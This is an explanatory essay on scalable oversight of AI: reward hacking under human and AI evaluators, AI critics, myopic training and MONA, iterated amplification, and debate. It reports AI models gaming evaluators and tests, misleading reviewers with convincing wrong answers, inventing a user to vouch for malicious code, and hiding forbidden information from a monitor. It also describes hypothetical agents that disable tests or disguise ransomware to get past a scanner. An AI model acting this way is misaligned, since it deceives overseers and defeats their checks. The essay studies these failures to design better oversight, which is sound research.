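These are rough measurements of d in the patch example. If honest work is approved 60% of the time, both question-answering results fall below the 40% threshold, while the programming result stays above it. Training the model lowered d, so d isn't a fixed property of the reviewer. The reviewers were still trying, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

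The trained models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. So asking for an explanation, as Leike and colleagues suggest for yes-or-no questions, did not enable evaluators to judge these answers reliably. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators had little time, so the exact rates may not carry over to other settings.

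AI judges have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded when an AI evaluator judged its solutions favorably. The model's accuracy improved at first but collapsed after long training, while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get the evaluator to approve wrong solutions. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that when an AI judge watched for cheating during training, the cheating that remained more often came with explanations that made it look innocent.

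Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems are learning to game their grading as they become more complex (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He described a safety test in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub and, when a human maintainer stood in its way, invented a user to vouch for it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs 2026) also reports from the lectures that systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. An agent that does this can lower d on purpose, whereas in Wen and colleagues' experiments training could lower d without the model aiming to.

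### Can AI critics restore the lead?

If the agent's work has become too good for the reviewer to judge, another model might point out what the reviewer missed. Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries of long texts. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a model and found about 50% more flaws. To check that the labelers weren't just accepting bad critiques, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a planted flaw. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help. The share of their critiques that were valid was about the same, 73% without help and 71% with it.

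If reviewers caught disguised flaws in patches at those rates, and honest patches were approved 60% of the time, disguised patches would be approved 73% of the time without a critic and 55% with one. Critiques would therefore shift the incentive from disguising flaws to writing honest patches. However, people had planted the flaws behind those rates, and nobody had trained a model to get past the critic.

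*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic trained on code into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. It caught more of these bugs than paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave such answers a similarly low rating in only 6% of cases.

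CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and flagged trivial ones much more often than people did, and people working with it fell in between. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI critics checking dataset labels raised false alarms on roughly 5% to 15% of all items. False alarms matter because they can lower a, the approval rate for honest work. Suppose a critic raises d to 0.45 but also makes the reviewer reject one in ten honest patches that would otherwise have passed. Honest approval falls from 60% to 54%, just below the 55% for disguised patches, so the agent again gets more reward by hiding flaws.

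A detailed AI critique also influences which issues human supervisors look at, according to *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026). A reviewer given a list of eight minor problems with the login patch might spend their time on the session code instead of the password reset. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new consistent biases, which would be worse for training than random mistakes. In two studies of people judging with AI help, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it hard to give useful assistance to people who know that the AI is usually right.

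The critic also needs an overseer, and it helps only if checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw, which is a narrower version of the original premise. For the login patch this is true if the critique suggests the two-browser test. But a critic that can't explain where the flaw is gives a reviewer little help, and Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could recognize flawed answers without managing to explain what was wrong. They saw no clear trend of this gap closing in larger models.

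Training a critic also requires people who can recognize a good critique. Inserting bugs made this easier for McAleese and colleagues' contractors, because they knew what a good critique should mention. On code without inserted bugs, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a weak model's critique only if it is relevant and the strong model's revised answer is correct, which also requires a way to know the right answer. McAleese and colleagues worked with short code and did not test flaws that span several files, like the one in the login patch.

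According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

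## Does myopic training need an overseer who can foresee consequences?

An agent that works in many steps can prepare a trick in one step and benefit from it in a later one. Suppose the company adds the two-browser test to its automatic checks, so that the login patch now fails. The coding agent could first move the test files to a new folder, which stops that test from running, and then submit the patch. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with either step. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it trains the agent to choose each action to maximize the sum of the scores that follow. When the patch is approved, training gives some of the credit to the folder move that made approval possible.

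Myopic training cuts off that credit. The overseer scores each action at once, and later scores have no influence on how training treats it. In symbols, ordinary training looks for actions that maximize

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the score for the current action, r₂ the score for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. Myopic training sets γ to 0, which leaves only r₁.

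If the overseer scored only immediate results, the agent would never learn to take preparatory steps, such as reading the password-reset code before fixing it. The overseer therefore gives approval feedback, a score for a single action based on how good the overseer expects it to be, including its later effects. Christiano proposed such "approval-directed" agents in 2014. An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so its decisions are limited by the weaker of the two. In chess, it would play the moves that the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

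The size of the scores matters as well as their order. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent can drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the better choice 1 point and the other 0, driving across has an expected score of 0.99, and the agent drives. If a detour instead scores 0, a safe crossing scores 1, and driving onto a collapsing bridge scores −1,000, the expected score for driving is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and the agent takes the detour.

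Myopic training is different from myopic thinking, which means choosing actions without regard to their long-term consequences. An agent trained on one-step scores may still think far ahead, because it has to predict which actions the overseer will expect to lead to good results later.

### Turning approval into reward

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes agents much harder to train and has no clear safety benefit. Part of the argument is mathematical. Let M(s,a) be the overseer's approval of action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Ngo turns this approval into an ordinary reward:

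R = M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. An ordinary agent does best by always choosing the action with the highest long-run value, Q. The first line below is the equation that defines Q, and the second puts M in its place and writes out R:

Q(s,a) = R + γ max Q(s′,a′)

M(s,a) = [M(s,a) − γ max M(s′,a′)] + γ max M(s′,a′).

The last two terms cancel, so the second line is always true and M satisfies the definition of Q. Only one function satisfies that definition in a task that ends, so an ordinary agent trained on R and a myopic agent trained on M have the same best policy, which is to take the action with the highest approval.

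In a two-step example with γ = 1, the coding agent can either read the password-reset code first or write a patch immediately.

| First action | Approval | Highest approval at the next step | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | 8 | 10 | 8 − 10 = −2 |
| Write a patch | 5 | 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 |

Nothing follows the last step, so its reward equals its approval. Reading first and then taking the best next action earns −2 + 10 = 8, while patching first earns −1 + 6 = 5. These totals match the original approvals that the myopic agent compares, so both it and the ordinary agent read first.

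The conversion also works in reverse. If an ordinary reward makes a dangerous plan the best one, an overseer who scores each action by its long-run value under that reward will train a myopic agent to follow the same plan. So scoring one step at a time cannot make an agent safe by itself, because safety also depends on where the scores come from.

### Which mistakes are worse?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted the conversion and agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking. Shah's defense was that when people assign scores, a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest, whereas a small mistake in approval is unlikely to.

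Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. Someone approving individual moves would not have approved the circling. Shah conceded that converting that person's approvals into rewards would give an equally harmless result, but people who design rewards usually write something simple instead, such as a point for every target hit.

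Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the agent is rewarded with a point per berry, it has reason to acquire power and resources, since these help it get more berries. But if the overseer approves of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries, the agent has the same reason. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove if it saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries. Ngo pointed out that an overseer who gave rewards could also notice the attempt and penalize it.

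Shah and Ngo disagreed about how people judge actions. Shah thought that people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and often reject an action without calculating its results. For example, most people reject killing one person to give their organs to five others, and Shah doubted that they do so by predicting outcomes. Ngo expected this reliance on habit to fail for agents that come up with new strategies, because nobody has habits that cover them. The overseer would then have to predict where an action leads and judge the result, which amounts to working out a reward in its head.

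Ngo also argued that an overseer who looks ahead can be manipulated by what it foresees. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and its plan includes propaganda in favor of AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, is persuaded by the propaganda in its own prediction, and gives the paragraph a higher score. An overseer whose predictions are too vague to contain the propaganda would avoid this, but those predictions might also be too vague to guide the agent. To approve an early order of bolts for a rocket, for instance, the overseer has to foresee which bolts the rocket will need.

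### Both sides assumed a smarter overseer

Ngo's main complaint was that approval requires a lot of foresight. An agent that learns Go from wins and losses needs an overseer who can recognize a win. An overseer who trains it by approval would have to understand the advantages of each move beforehand, and Ngo estimated that this would have delayed AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, by years or decades. Similarly, if an agent sends an email, an overseer who gives rewards can wait for the reply before judging it, but one who gives approval can't. Ngo concluded that the overseer needs to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps significantly so.

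Shah replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait a century to score an action, and that developers can't yet trust the agent to make those predictions. For tasks such as superhuman Go, Shah pointed to amplification and debate, which aim to give a human enough AI help that the combination is a more powerful overseer than the agent. The agent could then become better than any human without becoming better than its overseer, and it would still be worth training because it is faster than the overseer.

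Shah then conceded that anyone hoping for an agent more powerful than its overseer is relying on the agent to generalize well, and that myopic training may not produce better generalization than ordinary training. Ngo said that he, too, had mainly been considering an overseer smarter than the agent. So neither was defending myopic training for agents more capable than their overseers.

### Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

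Five years later Shah was the senior author of a more precise version. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The score for an action is

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The agent acts, the overseer scores the action without using what actually happens afterwards, and training adjusts the agent's choice of that action by that score alone.

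In the login example, suppose the reviewer gives 1 point for moving the test files and 3 for reading the password-reset code, which seems more useful. If the agent moves the files, its flawed patch passes and earns 10 points. If it reads the code, it writes a sound but complicated fix that earns 7. Ordinary training uses the totals, 11 and 10, so it reinforces moving the files. MONA uses only the immediate scores, 1 and 3, so it reinforces reading the code, even though the reviewer doesn't know that moving the files disables a test.

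Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent told to make money discovers that it can send out ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code. Ordinary training against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the code unless the overseer sees some use in it. This holds even if the overseer has never thought of compression as a way to hide code.

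The paper formalizes this in a theorem. An agent has an incentive to control something if it lies on a causal path from the agent's action to a score used to train that action. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and score. In MONA, they run only through the immediate situation and the current action's scores, so the agent has no incentive to set up a later trick.

The proof does not depend on how capable the overseer is. Even an overseer who scored actions at random would give the agent no reason to prepare a trick, though the agent would learn nothing useful. The theorem does require that approval never depend on what actually happens later.

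But removing the incentive doesn't guarantee good behavior. If the folder move had looked like a helpful clean-up and earned 4 points, the agent would have learned it under MONA, and the flawed patch would have passed at the next step. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a search for tricks. An agent might also pursue long-term goals that it picked up in some other way.

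MONA also does not prevent single-step tricks. In its original form, the login patch is one action that the reviewer wrongly approves, and MONA rewards it just as ordinary training does. The same applies to a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. The paper recommends making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Nobody knows how small a safe step would have to be for an agent far more capable than people, but it might be very small.

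### What happened in the experiments

The paper compares ordinary training and MONA in three environments. In the two that use language models, both methods receive the same scores and differ only in whether later scores are used to train earlier actions.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but nobody scored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the whole problem. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The agent trained with MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the separate tests.

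The loan task tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. The agent summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality, which the researchers had made a perfect predictor of the right decision. Cash flow predicted the right decision only 70% of the time. The agent with ordinary training scored almost perfectly without triggering the monitor by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances as a strength for a Welsh applicant and a concern for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The agent trained with MONA scored about 70%, the most possible without using nationality, and the same change barely affected its score.

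The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, while those that optimized over one step did not.

In these experiments, the overseer was never weaker than the agent. In the loan task, the monitor was the same model as the agent. In the coding task, the researchers told the agent to be a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve, but gave no such instruction to the model scoring its tests. In the discussion below *MONA*, their blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that this made the overseer stronger. They expect that a weaker model could also have scored the tests, because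 it is easy to judge whether a single test is correct. The experiments did not try this case, in which the overseer would need very little foresight.

### How good does the foresight have to be?

With perfect approval, MONA finds the best policy for the task. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect overseer. If the approval of each action accurately measures how well an expert would do by taking over afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better. This is because the expert's own next action is always among the agent's options, and the agent departs from it only for something at least as good.

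*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that maximizing step-by-step scores leads to the best final outcome only if the scores rank the agent's options correctly. For one-step scores, this means the highest-scoring action must also be the best one for the outcome. The overseer can be wrong about how much an action will help, provided it still ranks the best action first. A score based only on the latest observation can get the ranking wrong because it leaves out earlier evidence. For example, a reviewer who sees only the final patch and a clean test report would not know that the agent had moved the tests.

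In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to perfect approval. With more noise, the one-step agent failed at the task more often. Letting it optimize over a few more steps made up for this, and even with a lot of noise, some number of steps let the agent do well without blocking the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced perfect approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behavior, another predicted whether it belonged to the trick, and the agent's score was the difference between their outputs.

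| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original paper. The agent in the last row trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may not have learned enough to do either the task or the trick. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have improved its work or brought the trick back.

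### When the overseer can't see why an action is good

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. If an agent proposes a move like that during myopic training, its overseer has to score the move without understanding it.

The overseer could approve the move on trust. But then the agent gets approved for seeming to have good reasons, and a stronger agent can learn to seem to have them when it doesn't, just as Wen and colleagues' models learned to argue for wrong answers. Asking the agent to explain itself may help the overseer understand, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also makes single-step tricks more likely. Relying on a better forecaster isn't safe either. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The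 overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would do well.

If the overseer refuses to approve what it doesn't understand, the agent will probably never learn moves like AlphaGo's move 37. It can still exceed the overseer in speed and scale, and it can learn new strategies if it can explain them to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss for systems far more capable than people, where a plan that nobody understands might be brilliant or disastrous. They advise against using MONA on the systems of 2025, because people could still mostly detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

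Finally, the overseer could wait to see the results before scoring each action. Ngo called this semi-myopia, since each action still gets its own score. This would work well in Go, where winning is exactly what the overseer wants, but in other tasks it can bring back the problem that myopic training was meant to solve. If a series of actions misleads the overseer about how well things turned out, the overseer will approve every one of them.

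Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the decision-maker read each summary, then scored the summary by how good the resulting decision was. The optimization was still myopic, but the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. At the extreme, an overseer who watches the whole task and traces the final reward back to each action is doing ordinary reinforcement learning by hand.

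Waiting briefly before judging an action is less risky than waiting longer. The discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post includes a recommendation for an agent that books restaurant tables: show the overseer the next screen, so that it notices when a click opens the menu instead of the booking page. This catches simple mistakes, but it would not have helped anyone judge AlphaGo's move 37, whose value became clear only much later in the game.

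## Can amplification keep the overseer ahead of the model?

When Ngo objected that approval feedback demands too much foresight, Shah's answer was to give the overseer AI help. Iterated amplification does this over and over, using help from the same model that the overseer is training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe it as a loop between a human expert, H, and a model, M:

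1. H takes a question and breaks it into subquestions.
2. Copies of M answer the subquestions, and H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Training adjusts M to give that final answer directly, without H or the other copies.
4. H gets the improved M as an assistant and moves on to harder questions.

H and the copies of M together form the assisted overseer, written Amp(M). In step 3, distillation, M learns to do what the whole group did, but faster. At first M answers at random, so H ignores it, and M learns to answer only the questions H can answer alone. M's answers to those questions then help H with slightly harder ones. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

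Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. The program chooses each move with a 1,600-step search guided by a neural network, then trains the network to predict the search's choice. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. But while the rules of Go determine who won, amplification's only standard for a good answer is the way H splits questions and combines answers.

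### Two rounds on the login patch

Suppose H wants to know whether the login patch is safe but can't keep the whole codebase in mind. M can already answer questions about one short piece of code.

In the first round, H asks what would end a thief's session after the owner changes the password, and splits the question into two parts. One copy of M reads the password-reset code and reports that it doesn't end old sessions. Another reads the original session code and reports that sessions expire after an hour. H concludes that only the one-hour timeout would end the thief's session, and training teaches M to give that answer directly.

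In the second round, H asks whether the patch is safe. One copy of M reports that the patch renews the session at every click. Another copy, which can now answer the question about the thief in one step, reports that only the timeout would end the session. H sees that the patch removes the only protection against thieves and rejects it. Training then teaches M to reject the patch without help.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the finished model may solve the problem in a completely different way from H, because training keeps only the answers, not the decomposition. The example also depends on H thinking to ask about a thief, which the reviewer who approved the patch never did.

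### The argument as an induction

Christiano hopes that M will stay aligned through every round and that its overseer will "always be smarter" than M. The reasoning is an induction:

- **Base case:** H is more capable than the untrained model, and H's judgments reflect what people want.
- **Amplification:** if M is aligned, H with several copies of M is also aligned, and is more capable than M.
- **Distillation:** a model that learns from this assisted overseer stays aligned and doesn't become more capable than the overseer.

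Suppose one number could measure ability, with H at 11 and M at 10. With copies of M, H reaches 13. Distillation loses a little, so the new M reaches 12, and H with copies of the new M reaches 15. The new M is more capable than H alone but less capable than H with its copies. The argument therefore assumes an overseer smarter than the agent, and it relies on assistance to keep the overseer ahead. Each round can also go wrong, so the risk of at least one failure grows with the number of rounds.

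Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification doesn't have to work very well. If ten copies of the model M do 10% better than one, M can still learn from them. Human organizations often outperform individuals even though their members have careers and office politics to manage. Copies of M don't have these problems, and they can work one after another.

Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of the plan, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, adds a condition about H. Amplification can reach arbitrarily high ability only if some people are above a threshold of general intelligence. A person above that threshold could eventually solve anything that any intelligent system could, given unlimited time, memory and equally intelligent assistants. If no such threshold exists, or if everyone is below it, amplification stops helping at some point.

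### Early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five puzzles with known answers. In one, M sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many shuffles. Write σᵏ(x) for the position of item x after k shuffles. The decomposition uses the fact that

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

To find an item's position after 40 shuffles, H asks M where it will be after 20, and then where an item in that position will be after another 20. M learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The loop needed 6,000 to 24,000 example decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples.

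But H was a hand-written program with built-in rules for splitting each puzzle. The experiments showed that the training loop could work, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested whether people can split up real problems.

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do difficult reasoning in small, separate pieces. The nonprofit Ought tested it by having people stand in for the model's copies, each working on a small part of a problem. These trials did not settle how far the idea extends. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites the recursive summarization of books in 2021 as an early success on a realistic task.

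### Does the human still start ahead?

M began the 2018 experiments by guessing at random, so H had an easy lead. Developers now start with pretrained models that already know a great deal. Xu and colleagues compared laypeople with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on 952 questions about facts, science, long texts and deception. The majority answer of up to three people was right 49.9% of the time, and the model was right 68.9%. People did better on only one of the eight datasets, a test of deception detection, where they scored 83.3% and the model scored 81.7%. Experts would probably do better than laypeople on the science questions, but the strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-5-mini.

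The induction could start one step later, with an H who is weaker than M when working alone but stronger than M when assisted by copies of it. Participants in a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues achieved this, performing better with a chatbot's help than the chatbot did alone.

Newer results are less encouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes a test on 3,957 safety-related questions in which Gemini divided each question into subtasks, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to people. This help raised people's accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%, slightly above Gemini's own 63.4%. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong, the help lowered people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%.

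An overseer can therefore be more accurate than M overall and still be a poor teacher. Training M on the assisted answers would give it fewer corrections of its mistakes than training it on the answers of people working alone. However, the test differed from amplification in an important way, because the model chose the subtasks. On one dataset it also filled in 96% of them, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

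### Which problems come apart?

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explicitly assumes that people can divide a task into clear smaller parts and can do very small instances of it. To defend a computer network, for example, a person might ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. In the smallest subtasks, someone only has to say whether one line in a log looks suspicious.

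Checking how files interact takes far more work than checking each file alone. The flaw in the login patch involves two files, and a codebase of 100 files has 4,950 pairs. Nobody would check them all by hand, but copies of a model could. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tests a system that keeps a long text outside the model and lets the model write programs that call other models on pieces of it. On a task that required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could write programs but not call helpers, 58 with one layer of helpers and 76 with three. The helpers were copies of GPT-5-mini, so even models weaker than the coordinator can add a lot.

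More layers can also make results worse. On a related task, the model Qwen3-Coder scored 48 with one layer of helpers and 32 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute its decline to programming errors that spread through the layers.

The way a problem is split matters too, as Zhang and colleagues found when they gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts:

| Problems solved | Alone | With helpers | With helpers and hints on splitting |
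|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did much worse with helpers until the researchers explained how to divide the work. This supports Christiano's view that a human coordinator can contribute something the copies lack. But the researchers already knew how to divide these problems, and an overseer might not know how to divide a new one.

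*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition. If each copy of the model has room for S symbols of working, the copies together can solve problems whose number of steps grows exponentially with S. A model working in a single context would need exponentially more room to solve them. But the proof doesn't show that a person could find a useful decomposition, or that anyone can state a question like "is this patch safe?" precisely enough for the theorem to apply.

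Xu and colleagues observed the effects of leaving the main question out of the split. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. They tested this on questions where the model had low confidence. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual questions, fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science, and did not change on deception detection. These figures are rough, since the test set had only 122 questions and people received just 0.5% of the subtasks on the long texts.

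The deception tests failed because the model based its subtasks on a conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and not on whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. H could make the same mistake with the login patch by checking whether each file is correct but not what else relied on the timeout. A dishonest model could also build a wrong argument whose flawed step nobody can locate, which debate researchers call an obfuscated argument. For tasks that don't split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes having specialists rule out wrong answers instead.

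H can also give the whole question to several copies of M and choose the best attempt. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real software bugs. GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67.0% of the bugs in one attempt. With eight attempts per bug, it produced at least one correct patch for 79.0% of the bugs, and an automated selector picked a correct patch for 76.4%.

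The selector doesn't have to be reliable on any single comparison. If it prefers the correct patch 60% of the time and its votes are independent, the majority of 101 votes will be right about 98% of the time. But more votes can't correct a mistake that the selector always makes. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that extra attempts can't help when M has no chance of producing a correct answer, and that producing more correct answers doesn't by itself make them easier to recognize.

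### Imitation or approval

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats two ways that M can learn from the assisted overseer as separate proposals. In imitative amplification, Amp(M) answers the question and M is trained to match that answer more closely. In approval-based amplification, M answers first and Amp(M) scores the answer. For the login patch, M learns to reproduce the overseer's verdict under imitative amplification, and to write a verdict the overseer will approve of under approval-based amplification.

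If M imitated H perfectly, it would answer as H does with M's help, the M giving that help would do the same, and so on forever. The limit is an endless tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". No real training run could reach it, but even after a few rounds M imitates a large group. In an example from a comment under Cotra's summary, H consults two copies of M each time. The first trained model imitates one person, the second imitates three (a person with two such assistants), and the nth imitates 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a million people after 20 rounds.

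Hubinger argues that HCH could be safe because it consists entirely of people whom developers can choose and instruct. It is less certain that HCH would also be highly capable. If some problems require a flash of insight that no group of people can reproduce by dividing up the work, HCH won't solve them.

In the limit, approval-based amplification places layers of models between the people, and each model tries to maximize the approval of the overseer it answers to. These models might offer ideas that no person would have had but that people could still recognize as good. They might also learn to make bad ideas convincing, the problem Wen and colleagues found in reward modeling. Hubinger therefore thinks safety is much harder to guarantee here. The limit can still be HCH if approval is based on how close M's answer is to what H would have said before seeing it.

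Imitation thus has the cleaner argument, but Christiano and colleagues expected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from Amp(M) and training M to maximize it. Christiano has also called approval the preferred approach to distillation.

### When the model passes its overseer

In one version of imitative amplification, the overseer, Amp(M), inspects M for deceptive or dangerous behavior each time M gets a new training target. Hubinger points out that the overseer is always at least as strong as any target M has learned from. But M can become stronger than its target, so the overseer may be weaker than M. In the earlier example, an overseer at 13 might train a model that reaches 14 instead of 12.

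This could happen through compression, where M finds a more efficient way to do what its target did. Suppose the assisted overseer reviews patches well but makes a careless mistake on one in ten. M might learn the general rule behind the reviews and apply it without the mistakes. Hubinger thinks amplification needs significant compression to compete with other ways of training AI, so developers can't simply rule compression out.

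In the 2018 experiments, M was always less accurate than the assisted overseer it imitated, but it started with no knowledge and learned only from that overseer. A pretrained model may know things about security that neither H nor the decomposition ever used. If it is trained by reinforcement learning on approval, it can also get ahead of the overseer by finding high-scoring answers that the overseer would never have produced. Even an overseer stronger than the model might miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

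As a safeguard, Hubinger proposes verifying that M is myopic in how it thinks. M would then choose its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to what HCH would say. A model that did consider the consequences of its answers might give H simpler and less useful ones, because H would then be easier to imitate in later rounds. A myopic model would have no reason to do this, or to deceive an inspector now so that it could act freely later.

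The check is meant to fill the gap in the induction when M overtakes its overseer. The overseer would only have to confirm this one fact about how M chooses its answers, not understand everything M knows or recognize every possible deception. Shah, like Ngo, doubted that myopic training would produce myopic thinking, so the overseer can't infer this fact from the training method. It would need tools for examining M's internal reasoning.

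Developers could run the check between rounds, but M might already have become deceptive and learned to hide it. They could instead make passing the check part of training, which might steer M away from deception from the start. Hubinger warns that M could then learn to obscure its reasoning enough to pass without being myopic.

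## What do the debate theorems assume about the judge and the debaters?

Amplification needs a human who asks the right questions. In the login example, H had to think of asking about a thief. Debate gives that job to a second copy of the model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game between two agents, usually called Alice and Bob, with the overseer as judge:

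1. Alice and Bob see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which of them told the most useful truth.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If Alice answers that the login patch is safe, Bob can suggest the two-browser test, and the judge runs it. If Alice can foresee this, she does better by rejecting the patch in her opening answer.

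### What a second debater adds

Complexity theory sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. To prove something about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can be as powerful as they like. Which questions H can settle then depends on who gets to speak:

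| Who speaks | What H can settle about a question q | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Is H(q) true? | P |
| Alice | Is there an x that makes H(q, x) true? | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | Is there an x that makes H(q, x, y) true for every y? | Σ₂P |
| Both, for polynomially many turns | The same, with "there is" and "for every" alternating | PSPACE |

P contains the questions that a polynomial-time program can answer by itself. NP also contains questions for which someone can give the program evidence it can check, such as a Hamiltonian cycle. Irving and colleagues compare NP to training a single agent, which can outperform the overseer only where the overseer can check its work.

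Once Bob can reply, H can also settle claims that no single piece of evidence would prove. For example, the claim "this chess move wins" has to hold against every reply. Alice names the move, and Bob looks for a reply that defeats it.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and computer scientists widely believe that it is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomial-length debate gives the right answer.

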